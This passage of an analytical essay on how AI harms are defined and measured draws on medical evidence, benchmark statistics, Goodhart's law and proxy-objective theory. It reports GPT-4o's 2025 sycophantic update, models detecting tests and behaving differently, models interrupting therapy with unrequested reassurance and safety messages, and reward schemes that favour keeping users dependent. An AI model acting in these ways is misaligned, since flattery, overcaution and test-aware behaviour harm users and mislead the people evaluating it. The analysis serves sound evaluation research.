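|---|---|---|
| Disease, which a clinician finds | Harm that testers find | Users who write in a second language get slightly worse advice, and none of them can tell |
| Illness, which a patient feels | Harm that users feel | A user grieves when the company replaces the version she was used to |
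| Sickness, which society recognises | Harm that the law recognises | The company leaks a user's medical details, and he can sue |

A developer who counts complaints will miss the worse advice, because each user sees only their own conversation, while one who counts policy-breaking replies will miss the grief. A court may offer nothing to the people affected in either case. If one person reports that an assistant harmed 50 people last year and another reports 5,000, the first thing to check is whether they counted the same kind of harm.

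According to *The concept of disease in the time of COVID-19*, judgements about disease and sickness tend to coincide on Wakefield's theory, because a dysfunction counts as a disease only if the community considers it harmful. A company that tests only for harms it could be sued over similarly ties harm to social recognition, in this case by the law. That is understandable, but its tests can miss new kinds of injury, which the law usually recognises only after people have suffered them for some time.

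### When one person's benefit is another's harm

Stegenga argues that calling an effect a harm is a value judgement. His example is methylphenidate (Ritalin), a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Studies suggest that it makes children move less and interact less with other people. A tired teacher may welcome this, while someone who thinks children should run about and play together may see it as a harm. Stegenga adds that the drug does not improve children's own reports of well-being or their academic performance. His reading of the evidence is harsher than that of many clinical guidelines, which recommend the drug. But his main point doesn't depend on that reading, because the teacher and the critic could agree on how much less a child moves and still disagree about whether that is a harm.

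The distress assistant could produce a similar disagreement. It might keep a man calm and occupied every evening, so that he stops calling his brother at midnight. The brother sleeps better and recommends the product. The developer would record this change as a benefit if it surveyed families, but as a harm if it counted how often users talk to other people.

Even people who agree on what is harmful may overlook harms that are small for each person. Stegenga imagines a drug that makes each patient gain two pounds. Patients and doctors probably wouldn't notice, let alone blame the drug, but the damage could be large across millions of people who already weigh too much. He objects to medicine's habit of treating harms as "adverse events", because a gradual change isn't an event. Similarly, if an AI assistant shortened every user's weekly conversations with friends by ten minutes, users would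 be unlikely to notice or report it.

Checklists can help people notice such things. After a meeting in 2019 about unnecessary medical care, a group of health researchers sorted the harms of tests and treatments into seven domains, with advice from four patient representatives. They worried that researchers concentrate on physical injury and neglect the rest. Their domains transfer fairly easily to the distress assistant:

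| Domain | What it could mean for the distress assistant |
|---|---|
| Physical impairment | Self-harm after a bad reply |
| Psychological distress | A delusion that grows stronger |
| Social disruption | Losing touch with friends |
| Disruption in connection to healthcare | Cancelling appointments because the assistant seems to be enough |
| Labelling | Coming to think of oneself as ill because the assistant suggested a diagnosis |
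| Financial impact | Paying for more and more hours of conversation |
| Treatment burden | Spending every evening on exercises the assistant recommends |

Lists made for AI systems look different. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise one by Weidinger and colleagues, which covers representational harms such as bias, toxicity, misinformation, privacy, autonomy, economic harms and environmental harms. Losing friends fits easily on the medical list but less easily on this one, where it might come under autonomy because the user has become too reliant on the model. The medical list has no category for the electricity used in training. Each list reflects the problems its compilers knew about, so a developer would do well to use both.

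A developer's choice of tests is better evidence of which harms it takes seriously than a long list of harms or a published definition of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are using, from an *operative* one, which determines what they do. A company may sincerely define safety as the prevention of all harm and then test only whether replies comply with its policy, which suggests that its operative concept is narrower than its manifest one.

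The health researchers thought patients should be central to deciding which harms matter most. There is a good case for giving users of AI systems the same role, since they are the most likely to name a harm that no engineer has thought of. But users can't report effects they don't notice, and they have no special authority to judge harm to strangers. If a developer consults only its customers, a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam email written by a model she never used will have no say in whether the developer lists her loss as a harm.

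### Could safety consist in passing a test?

Defining a safe system as one that passes an agreed test could end these arguments. This resembles operationalism, but has a more practical precedent in medicine, where doctors diagnose some diseases by a number. Hypertension, for example, is blood pressure above a certain limit. Boorse cites a textbook that put the highest normal diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) at 95 millimetres of mercury, and explains that such limits may reflect higher rates of illness and death among people whose readings fall beyond them.

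In 2017 American heart associations lowered the blood pressure limit for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of American adults counted as having hypertension from about 32 percent to about 46 percent, without any change in their blood pressure. European guidelines kept the older limit, so some people had hypertension under the American definition but not the European one.

Hypertension is still a reasonable concept. Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so doctors can argue about the limit by asking how many strokes each choice would prevent and how many people would take medication without benefit. Osteoporosis, which is defined by low bone density, is a similar but weaker case. In 2010 about 22 million women and 5.5 million men in the European Union met its definition. Binney explains that many people with low bone density never break a bone, and many with more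 normal density do. Some doctors have developed tools that predict fractures better by combining bone density with other risk factors. They could improve on bone density alone because they could check their predictions against actual fractures.

Researchers on Alzheimer's disease disagree about how far to take this approach. In 2024 a working group of the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, published criteria that let doctors diagnose the disease from certain abnormal results on brain scans or tests of blood or spinal fluid, even in a person with no memory problems. The tests detect amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain, or changes closely linked to it. The group argued that the disease begins years before the symptoms, and that doctors diagnose cancer without waiting for patients to feel ill. It did not recommend routine testing of people without symptoms.

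The International Working Group, another panel of specialists, wants to keep symptoms in the definition. With narrow exceptions, it describes people who have abnormal tests and normal memory as at risk of the disease. Its members point out that many such people will never develop dementia, and that telling them they have Alzheimer's may frighten them for nothing. (On the list of seven domains, this harm would come under labelling.)

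Boorse's theory doesn't automatically support either group. He accepts diseases without symptoms, but he distinguishes a disease from something that merely tends to produce one. Having an appendix is necessary for appendicitis, but only appendicitis is a disease. A person with amyloid plaques and a good memory has an early disease if the amyloid already stops some brain tissue from working normally, but only a risk if it just makes later damage more likely. Researchers can't settle which of these is true by choosing a definition.

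The drug aducanumab shows why the difference matters. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. About four in ten patients on that dose had swelling or bleeding visible on brain scans, often without symptoms. The FDA's advisers opposed approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, which it judged reasonably likely to help patients. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm a benefit, saying it wanted to put the money into other treatments.

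People who define Alzheimer's disease as abnormal amyloid still want to know whether a drug preserves memory. Taken literally, their definition would mean that aducanumab treated the disease because it removed amyloid, and that a patient whose scan became normal had recovered even if she could no longer recognise her daughter. Supporters of the definition don't reason this way. Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months. Researchers had to measure the decline to learn this, and would have had to under either definition of the disease.

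A regulator could similarly declare an assistant safe if 98 percent of its replies comply with a policy. Under that definition, the agreeable update would have made the distress assistant safer because it improved the reply score, even though total harm rose by half. People would still want to know whether users were getting hurt, but they would need a word other than "safe" to describe that.

The threshold could still be a useful rule for deciding which products to allow if the regulator treated it as cardiologists treat the blood pressure threshold of 130/80. Cardiologists can say which strokes that threshold is meant to prevent, and they change it when the evidence changes.

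## How much does a test that finds no harm prove?

An AI system that shows no harm in a test may still cause harm at a low rate. Suppose a developer sends a chat assistant 520 requests for scam emails and it refuses every one. (AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.) An assistant that complies with one such request in 1,000 would still have a 59 percent chance of refusing all 520.

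### The rule of three

Let p be the true probability that the assistant complies with a request. If the requests are independent, the probability that it refuses all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

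p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. With 520 clean requests, the limit is 0.58 percent, which still allows about 5,800 harmful replies in a million such requests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming that nobody had died in their keyhole operations.

The limit is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had such a reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old dye's risk. But if the radiologists already expected the new dye to be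 about as risky as the old one, and were 95 percent sure that its risk was below 0.75 percent, Bayes' theorem gives a limit of 0.11 percent after the same 167 patients. The difference comes entirely from what the radiologists believed beforehand, so an evaluator who reports a limit based on prior beliefs should also report those beliefs.

Using the upper limit can also be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule's limit of 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2 percent, while the best estimate of that rate put it at about 5 percent. Similarly, a developer who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a program that monitors a model for misconduct will take the first real alarm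 less seriously than they should.

### Common harms and rare ones

An upper limit doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur of the research group APIsec Research Labs, calculates this with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Kaur compares a harm rate of p with a rate half as high. After n clean trials the ratio is

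Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If Λ is 0.1, someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now consider the lower one ten times as likely as the higher. For small p, reaching that value of Λ takes about 4.6/p trials that find no harm.

| Higher rate p | Chance of 520 clean trials at that rate | Shift in odds from 520 clean trials | Clean trials for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7-fold | 458 |
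| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3-fold | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03-fold | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003-fold | 460,514 |

A model that fails once in 100 requests should fail about five times in a test of 520 requests, so a result with no failures would be surprising. But the test can't distinguish a model that fails once in 100,000 requests from one that fails half as often, because both will almost certainly pass.

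Kaur's defence of benchmarks succeeds for common harms. If failures occur at a true rate of 1 in 100, a test with 299 prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of finding none, and seven of the eight public test sets in the paper have that many prompts. Many of the distress assistant's failures would be at least this common, judging by OpenAI's difficult simulated conversations, in which 2 to 10 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the policy. A developer can measure rates like these with a few hundred well-chosen conversations, but it still has to show that bad replies correlate with injuries.

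The amount of evidence required also depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should demand a hundredfold shift in the odds, which takes 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, they can't get even a twofold shift for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. The 100,000-prompt limit is an assumption, and Kaur doesn't claim to know which harms are that rare.

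Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a limit for one. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have 80 percent power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With 520 prompts per model, the power is 23 percent. A developer who compares an update with the old version using that many prompts and finds no significant difference has therefore learned little about whether the update raised the harm rate.

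Kaur also calculates that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the higher harm rate would produce about five failures and the lower rate about three, so even one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a clean result could outweigh an observed harm.

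With enough trials, a clean result can be strong evidence that a model can't produce a harmful output. If a capable model would produce the output once in 1,000 attempts, then 10,000 clean attempts would be very strong evidence that the model can't produce it, at least in response to requests of that kind. Kaur's further claim, that a clean result is almost no evidence about this capability however many trials there are, is true only when the number of trials is far below 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable model produces the output in one attempt.

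### A better procedure or a longer test

Kaur shows that an evaluator can often learn more from a more discriminating procedure than from extra prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure produces harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A single attempt that finds nothing then gives

Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A benchmark that tests for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide equally strong evidence. If a more aggressive campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, each failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold. Even five failures (7.6-fold) are weaker evidence than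 one failure of the first campaign. Readers can't distinguish the two campaigns if a developer reports only how often attacks succeed against unsafe models.

The rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate q₁, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability. The estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves better when it detects a test. A red-teaming campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the red-teamer sends, because each message depends on earlier replies.

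A developer with access to a model's internal workings can also make rare failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing that checking one reply per request can miss most of the requests that could produce harm. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, without any tricks to get around that training. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

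To estimate such probabilities without 10,000 samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled replies from that version, and corrected for how much more often it produced each reply. This is *importance sampling*. If x is a reply, h(x) is 1 when the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of samples, the estimate is

estimated harm rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x from the original model) / P(x from the unsafe version)

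Suppose that 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely from that version as from the original. The estimate is 250/(500 × 5,000), or 1 in 10,000. Estimating a rate that low reasonably well by counting the original model's failures would usually take tens of thousands of samples. Kaur's sample sizes still apply to evaluators who count clean replies, but importance sampling lets them estimate the rate from harmful replies instead.

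The method estimates the chance of a bad reply to a single request. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording can change this chance by several orders of magnitude, so the developer also needs to know which requests people will send. The researchers used their estimates for tested requests to predict average and worst-case harm on new ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a similar extrapolation, to deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. This extrapolation assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones and differ only in number.

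### When three over n is too low

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the test prompts are like real ones, and that the scorer recognises every harm. If any of these assumptions fails, the true limit may be higher.

Test designers often write many variations of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 0.58 percent to about 1.1 percent. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the families for exact work.

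Prompts also have to come from the right population. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chat assistants and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This may not matter for misuse, since a fraudster's requests could resemble the benchmark more than ordinary conversation does. Nobody seems to have published a large enough collection of real attacks to check. Suppose that a share s of real requests belongs to kinds that the test left out. At worst, every one of those requests leads to harm, so the limit becomes

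s + (1 − s) × 3/n

If s is 2 percent, the limit for 520 clean prompts is about 2.6 percent, and adding more prompts of the old kinds cannot bring it below 2 percent.

If the scorer recognises only half of harmful replies, the upper limit on the rate of harm doubles, because a clean score limits only the rate of recognised harm. When all three problems occur together, the limit for the 520 prompts is about 4.1 percent, seven times the original figure.

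### Power to detect benefit and power to detect harm

Drug trials often report that they found no significant serious harms. Stegenga argues that many of these trials had little chance of finding any, because their designers tried to maximise the power to detect benefits and gave up power to detect harms. He cites a group who recalculated the power of such trials to detect serious harms and got values between 0.07 and 0.37, which means the trials would have missed a real harm 63 to 93 percent of the time. These figures depend on how large a harm the group assumed, which Stegenga doesn't say.

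At these values, the reports prove little. If a trial wrongly reports a significant harm 5 percent of the time, Kaur's formula applies with power as q₁ and 0.05 as q₀. A report of no significant harm then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 1.5 at a power of 0.37, and by only 1.02 at a power of 0.07. At a power of 0.80, the factor would be almost five.

A trial can have high power to detect a benefit and low power to detect a serious harm, because benefits are often common and serious harms are often rare. Suppose 500 patients take a drug and 500 take a placebo. If the drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 49 percent, the trial has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If the drug also doubles the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 percent, the trial has only about a 25 percent chance of detecting that.

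Trial designers can make this difference larger. They often exclude elderly patients and those with other diseases, because similar patients give less variable results. In ASSENT-2, a large heart trial, doctors could exclude anyone with another disorder that they thought increased the patient's risk. This protected those patients from an experimental treatment, but it also removed the people most likely to reveal its harms. Some designers also give the drug to patients before the trial begins, then drop the ones who do badly. Trials also tend to last only as long as it takes to see a benefit. Researchers did not find that methylphenidate (Ritalin) stunts children's growth until three years after treatment began.

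Harmed patients may also leave a trial before anyone records what happened to them. Stegenga cites a review of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals. Forty-seven percent of the reports gave no information about patients who withdrew because of harms.

In *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, Singh and Loke (2012) warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. They describe varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Many smokers have heart disease or psychiatric conditions, but the trials before approval largely excluded people with these conditions. A later analysis combining 14 trials found that serious heart problems were more common among people taking the drug, although researchers have disputed this and similar findings.

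Researchers can also record harms and then exclude them from the analysis. In a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, 14 patients on the drug and 6 on placebo had bladder tumours. The investigators excluded 11 tumours that appeared within a year, because they thought the drug could not have caused them so soon. That left 6 on the drug and 3 on placebo. Singh and Loke think a year may be long enough for the drug to speed up a cancer. They put the early tumours back and removed one benign tumour from the placebo group, which gave 14 against 5, a statistically significant difference.

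Stegenga's contrast needs qualifying, because trials often have low power to detect benefits too. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, examined the main results of 23,551 trials and estimated that most had much less power to detect the treatments' actual effects than the 80 or 90 percent that designers aim for. But a company has a strong financial reason to run another trial after missing a benefit, and no such reason after missing a harm.

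### The same choices in AI evaluation

The closest parallel in AI is the A/B test. A company that compares two versions of the distress assistant usually recruits enough users to detect a change in how often people return or how highly they rate a conversation. Far fewer users get hurt than give ratings, so the same test may have little power to detect a rise in injuries. If the company surveys only people who still use the assistant after a month, it will also miss anyone who left because the assistant made them worse.

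Unlike clinical trials that exclude high-risk patients, safety benchmarks and red teaming are designed to find harm. OpenAI, for example, built its first mental-health and emotional-reliance tests from cases that its models had handled badly. But a test can have high power to detect one harm and none to detect another. Some common design choices favour harms that show up quickly in a single reply, although nobody appears to have measured how much these choices reduce a test's power to detect other harms.

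If an assistant begins to agree with a user's delusion only after 30 messages, a test that stops after ten cannot detect this, even if the developer runs it 500,000 times. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed stop after one reply.

Simulated users make tests cheaper and easier to repeat. If they all behave alike, they also make small differences between two versions of a model easier to detect. Trial designers get the same advantage from recruiting similar patients, with a similar drawback. If no simulated user ever contradicts itself, leaves out the most important fact or returns every night for months, the developer can't find the harms that depend on such behaviour.

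Leaving out vulnerable people could matter most. Suppose that 2 percent of the assistant's users are vulnerable, that it seriously harms one in 50 of them, and that it harms nobody else. A study of 1,000 users that excludes vulnerable people will find no harm. If it includes them in their usual proportion, it will have 20 vulnerable participants and about a one in three chance of finding even one case of serious harm. A study of 150 vulnerable users would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

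The smaller study is far more informative, but an ethics board is more likely to refuse it. A board might still allow researchers to follow vulnerable people who already use the assistant, with a clinician ready to step in, but stepping in would prevent some of the injuries the researchers were trying to count.

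## What happens to unmeasured harms when systems are trained and selected on measured ones?

A test with little power to detect a harm leaves that harm as common as it was. But developers also train models to score well on tests and release the best-scoring of several versions, which can make an unmeasured harm more common.

Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure used as a target tends to stop reflecting what people chose it to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation in 1975 about monetary policy. It also applies to a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a state test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Her students' scores no longer showed what they knew.

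Using a measure as a target can also do damage when the measure stays accurate. Suppose another teacher is honest, and her students get better at basic skills, but only because she has dropped the lessons in which they wrote stories and debated. Their scores are accurate, but the test doesn't cover the abilities that suffered.

### Paying for the work that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how much an employer should pay for measured results when a worker also has duties that nobody can measure. In their teaching example, the school can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. If the measurement of basic skills has no error, their formula for the best bonus per unit of measured results reduces to

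bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how quickly one task gets harder for the teacher as she does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as she does more of it.

Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured skills. If drilling for the test leaves the teacher with less energy for discussion, so that C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If the tasks compete completely, the best bonus is zero, even though the school can measure basic skills perfectly. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, so that C₁₂ is −0.5, the best bonus rises to 1.5.

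Home renovation is a more extreme case. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without them. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's effort away from these qualities, so the best contract pays a fixed price. This assumes that effort moves freely between tasks and that the builder will do some decent work without a bonus.

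A language model doesn't get tired, so the theory applies most directly to the people who build it. If managers judge a team by its refusal score, the engineers will spend their time on refusals. But behaviours can conflict within the model too, because a single reply can't both endorse a user's delusion and question it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. By the same reasoning, a developer could employ some people to look for unmeasured harms, and not judge those people by any score.

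### Dividing ten units of effort

Suppose the distress assistant causes harm through bad advice, which the developer measures, and through dependence, which it doesn't. The developer has ten units of effort. If it spends a units on bad advice and b units on dependence, total harm is

100/(1 + a) + 100/(1 + b)

| Effort on bad advice | Effort on dependence | Harm from bad advice | Harm from dependence | Total harm |
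|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.1 | 100.0 | 109.1 |

A developer who starts with an even split and gradually moves all its effort to bad advice will see its measured results improve at every step. By the end, measured harm has fallen by 45 percent and total harm has more than tripled. Moving the last unit of effort prevents 0.9 units of harm from bad advice and allows another 50 from dependence. (This is one way in which the surrogate paradox can arise.)

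If the developer made no effort, total harm would be 200, so even the last row is better than doing nothing. Working on measured harms increases total harm only when it removes something that was protecting people from the unmeasured ones. The developer may not know what that protection was. It could be an employee who reads conversations out of curiosity, or a tendency to give candid answers that the model learned from its training text.

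### Leaving something out of the objective

In the effort example, a neglected harm returns to the level it would have had anyway, but optimisation can make it worse than that. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one reduces another.

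Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The machine maximises only revenue and quality. Suppose it starts with 3 units of each of these, and keeps them equal to each other as it works:

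| | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first, so designers who checked midway would find that the proxy had worked well. Total value then falls below its starting level, while the machine's score keeps rising.

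Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If any diversity were left, the machine could trade a little of it for more revenue and score higher. The lowest possible value may still be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push the value to the person below any given level. If the compactness condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can avoid this result.

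The theorem describes the result of endless optimisation, but developers stop training after a limited time. An evaluator can't use the theorem to tell whether a particular update still falls in the early stage, when every attribute improves. Nobody knows how close today's assistants are to the point where one attribute can improve only if another gets worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies can work. If the machine has to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, each gain in its score is a real gain. Or a person can inspect the world at regular intervals and rewrite the objective to include whatever matters most then. This works if the machine changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. But the person in their model sees the whole state of the world at each inspection, including everything the objective left out. The developer of the distress assistant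 never observed dependence, so it can't rewrite the assistant's objective in response.

An objective can also go wrong when it includes the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which a small reward for a step towards the goal leads a system to stay at that step forever. Suppose the distress assistant earns 100 points when a user recovers and 5 points for each pleasant evening of conversation. If a user who recovers stays away for the next 49 evenings, recovery earns an average of 2 points an evening, while keeping the user talking earns 5.

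### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, it rewarded the model partly for pleasing people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely when reward signals score them highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

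The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test tracked it. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

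OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

A larger A/B test would probably have made the mistake more likely, because it would have given stronger evidence that users liked the new model. People give a thumbs-up moments after reading a reply, before they find out whether the advice was good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

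OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory well, since a new reward for something easy to count reduced the influence of the signal that had been protecting users. But the explanation is tentative and comes from the company itself. OpenAI also describes the model's responses without reporting how many people they hurt.

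The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let some users try new models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This last commitment may be the most valuable, because testers may notice a new kind of harm that a sycophancy test would miss.

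OpenAI began publishing its emotional-reliance scores later in 2025. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on each of six tests for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI also says the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. Its explanation of these tests doesn't discuss sycophancy separately, though the company may still check for it before a release.

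### Can safety training do harm?

The GPT-4o update made a model too agreeable, but training can also make a model too protective. BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* using prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until they learn that they can bear it. A therapist who calms them down halfway through interrupts the treatment.

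The researchers gave four models 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions. Three other language models graded each reply on six points, including whether it acknowledged the patient's distress and whether it suited the therapy. The replies almost always acknowledged the distress, with average scores between 0.91 and 1, but many then interrupted the therapy exercise. When one patient was reliving a car crash, the reference therapist only asked for a rating of the distress, while Qwen 3.5 told the patient to breathe slowly and remember that they were safe. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told another patient, who was remembering a hostage situation, to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

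Qwen, Gemini and OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B scored between 0.75 and 0.83 for therapeutic appropriateness in routine moments, but between 0.22 and 0.33 in moments of imminent risk. The paper gives two different scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in moments of imminent risk, 0.72 and 0.33. The imminent-risk scores are all imprecise because they come from only six moments.

The researchers also used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model helps a client challenge an unhelpful thought. All four models did well. The researchers then added signs of serious distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 exercises. Graders flagged safety messages in 31 percent of Sonnet's replies to these, up from 0.7 percent. GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate fell from 92 percent to 71 percent, while Qwen and Gemini hardly changed.

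BN and colleagues' numbers don't support their claim that the same models failed in both therapies. Qwen and Gemini often interrupted the exposure exercises and did well on the others, while Sonnet did best on exposure and then inserted the most safety messages. Some of those messages may also have been good practice, since a therapist might reasonably ask about self-harm when a client has just mentioned it.

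No clinician checked the grades, and the graders often disagreed. One grader's average score for therapeutic appropriateness was 0.52, and another's was 0.90. The most serious gap is that the researchers didn't compare these models with versions that had no safety training. The models could have learned from ordinary text to comfort people, so the study can't show that safety training caused the interruptions.

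Their complaint that evaluators confuse refusal with safety has better support. They cite Kanithi and colleagues, who found that models trained to refuse often failed to notice factual errors in clinical documents. A model can refuse every dangerous request and still miss a wrong dose. The reply to the car-crash patient would probably do well on an ordinary safety test, because it was kind and contained nothing dangerous. If a developer rewards reassurance in every conversation about distress, training will produce more of it, even in conversations where it gets in the way.

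### Tests made inside the industry

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026) that such problems affect the whole system of AI testing. The competition and incentives that shape the models also shape the tests. Developers compete on public benchmarks, so they organise their work around them. Some benchmark questions have ended up in the models' training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4.

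Gasser and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. Researchers have found evidence that AI models can also detect a test and behave differently during it, without being told to.

The argument goes too far in places. Gasser and colleagues write that models adapt to an evaluation while it is happening, but running a benchmark normally leaves a model unchanged. The result affects the next version only if somebody trains on it or uses it to choose between candidates, and a developer can keep some tests out of both training and selection. Gasser and colleagues also consider it inevitable that every metric will decay, but doctors have aimed for lower blood pressure for decades, and lowering it still prevents strokes.

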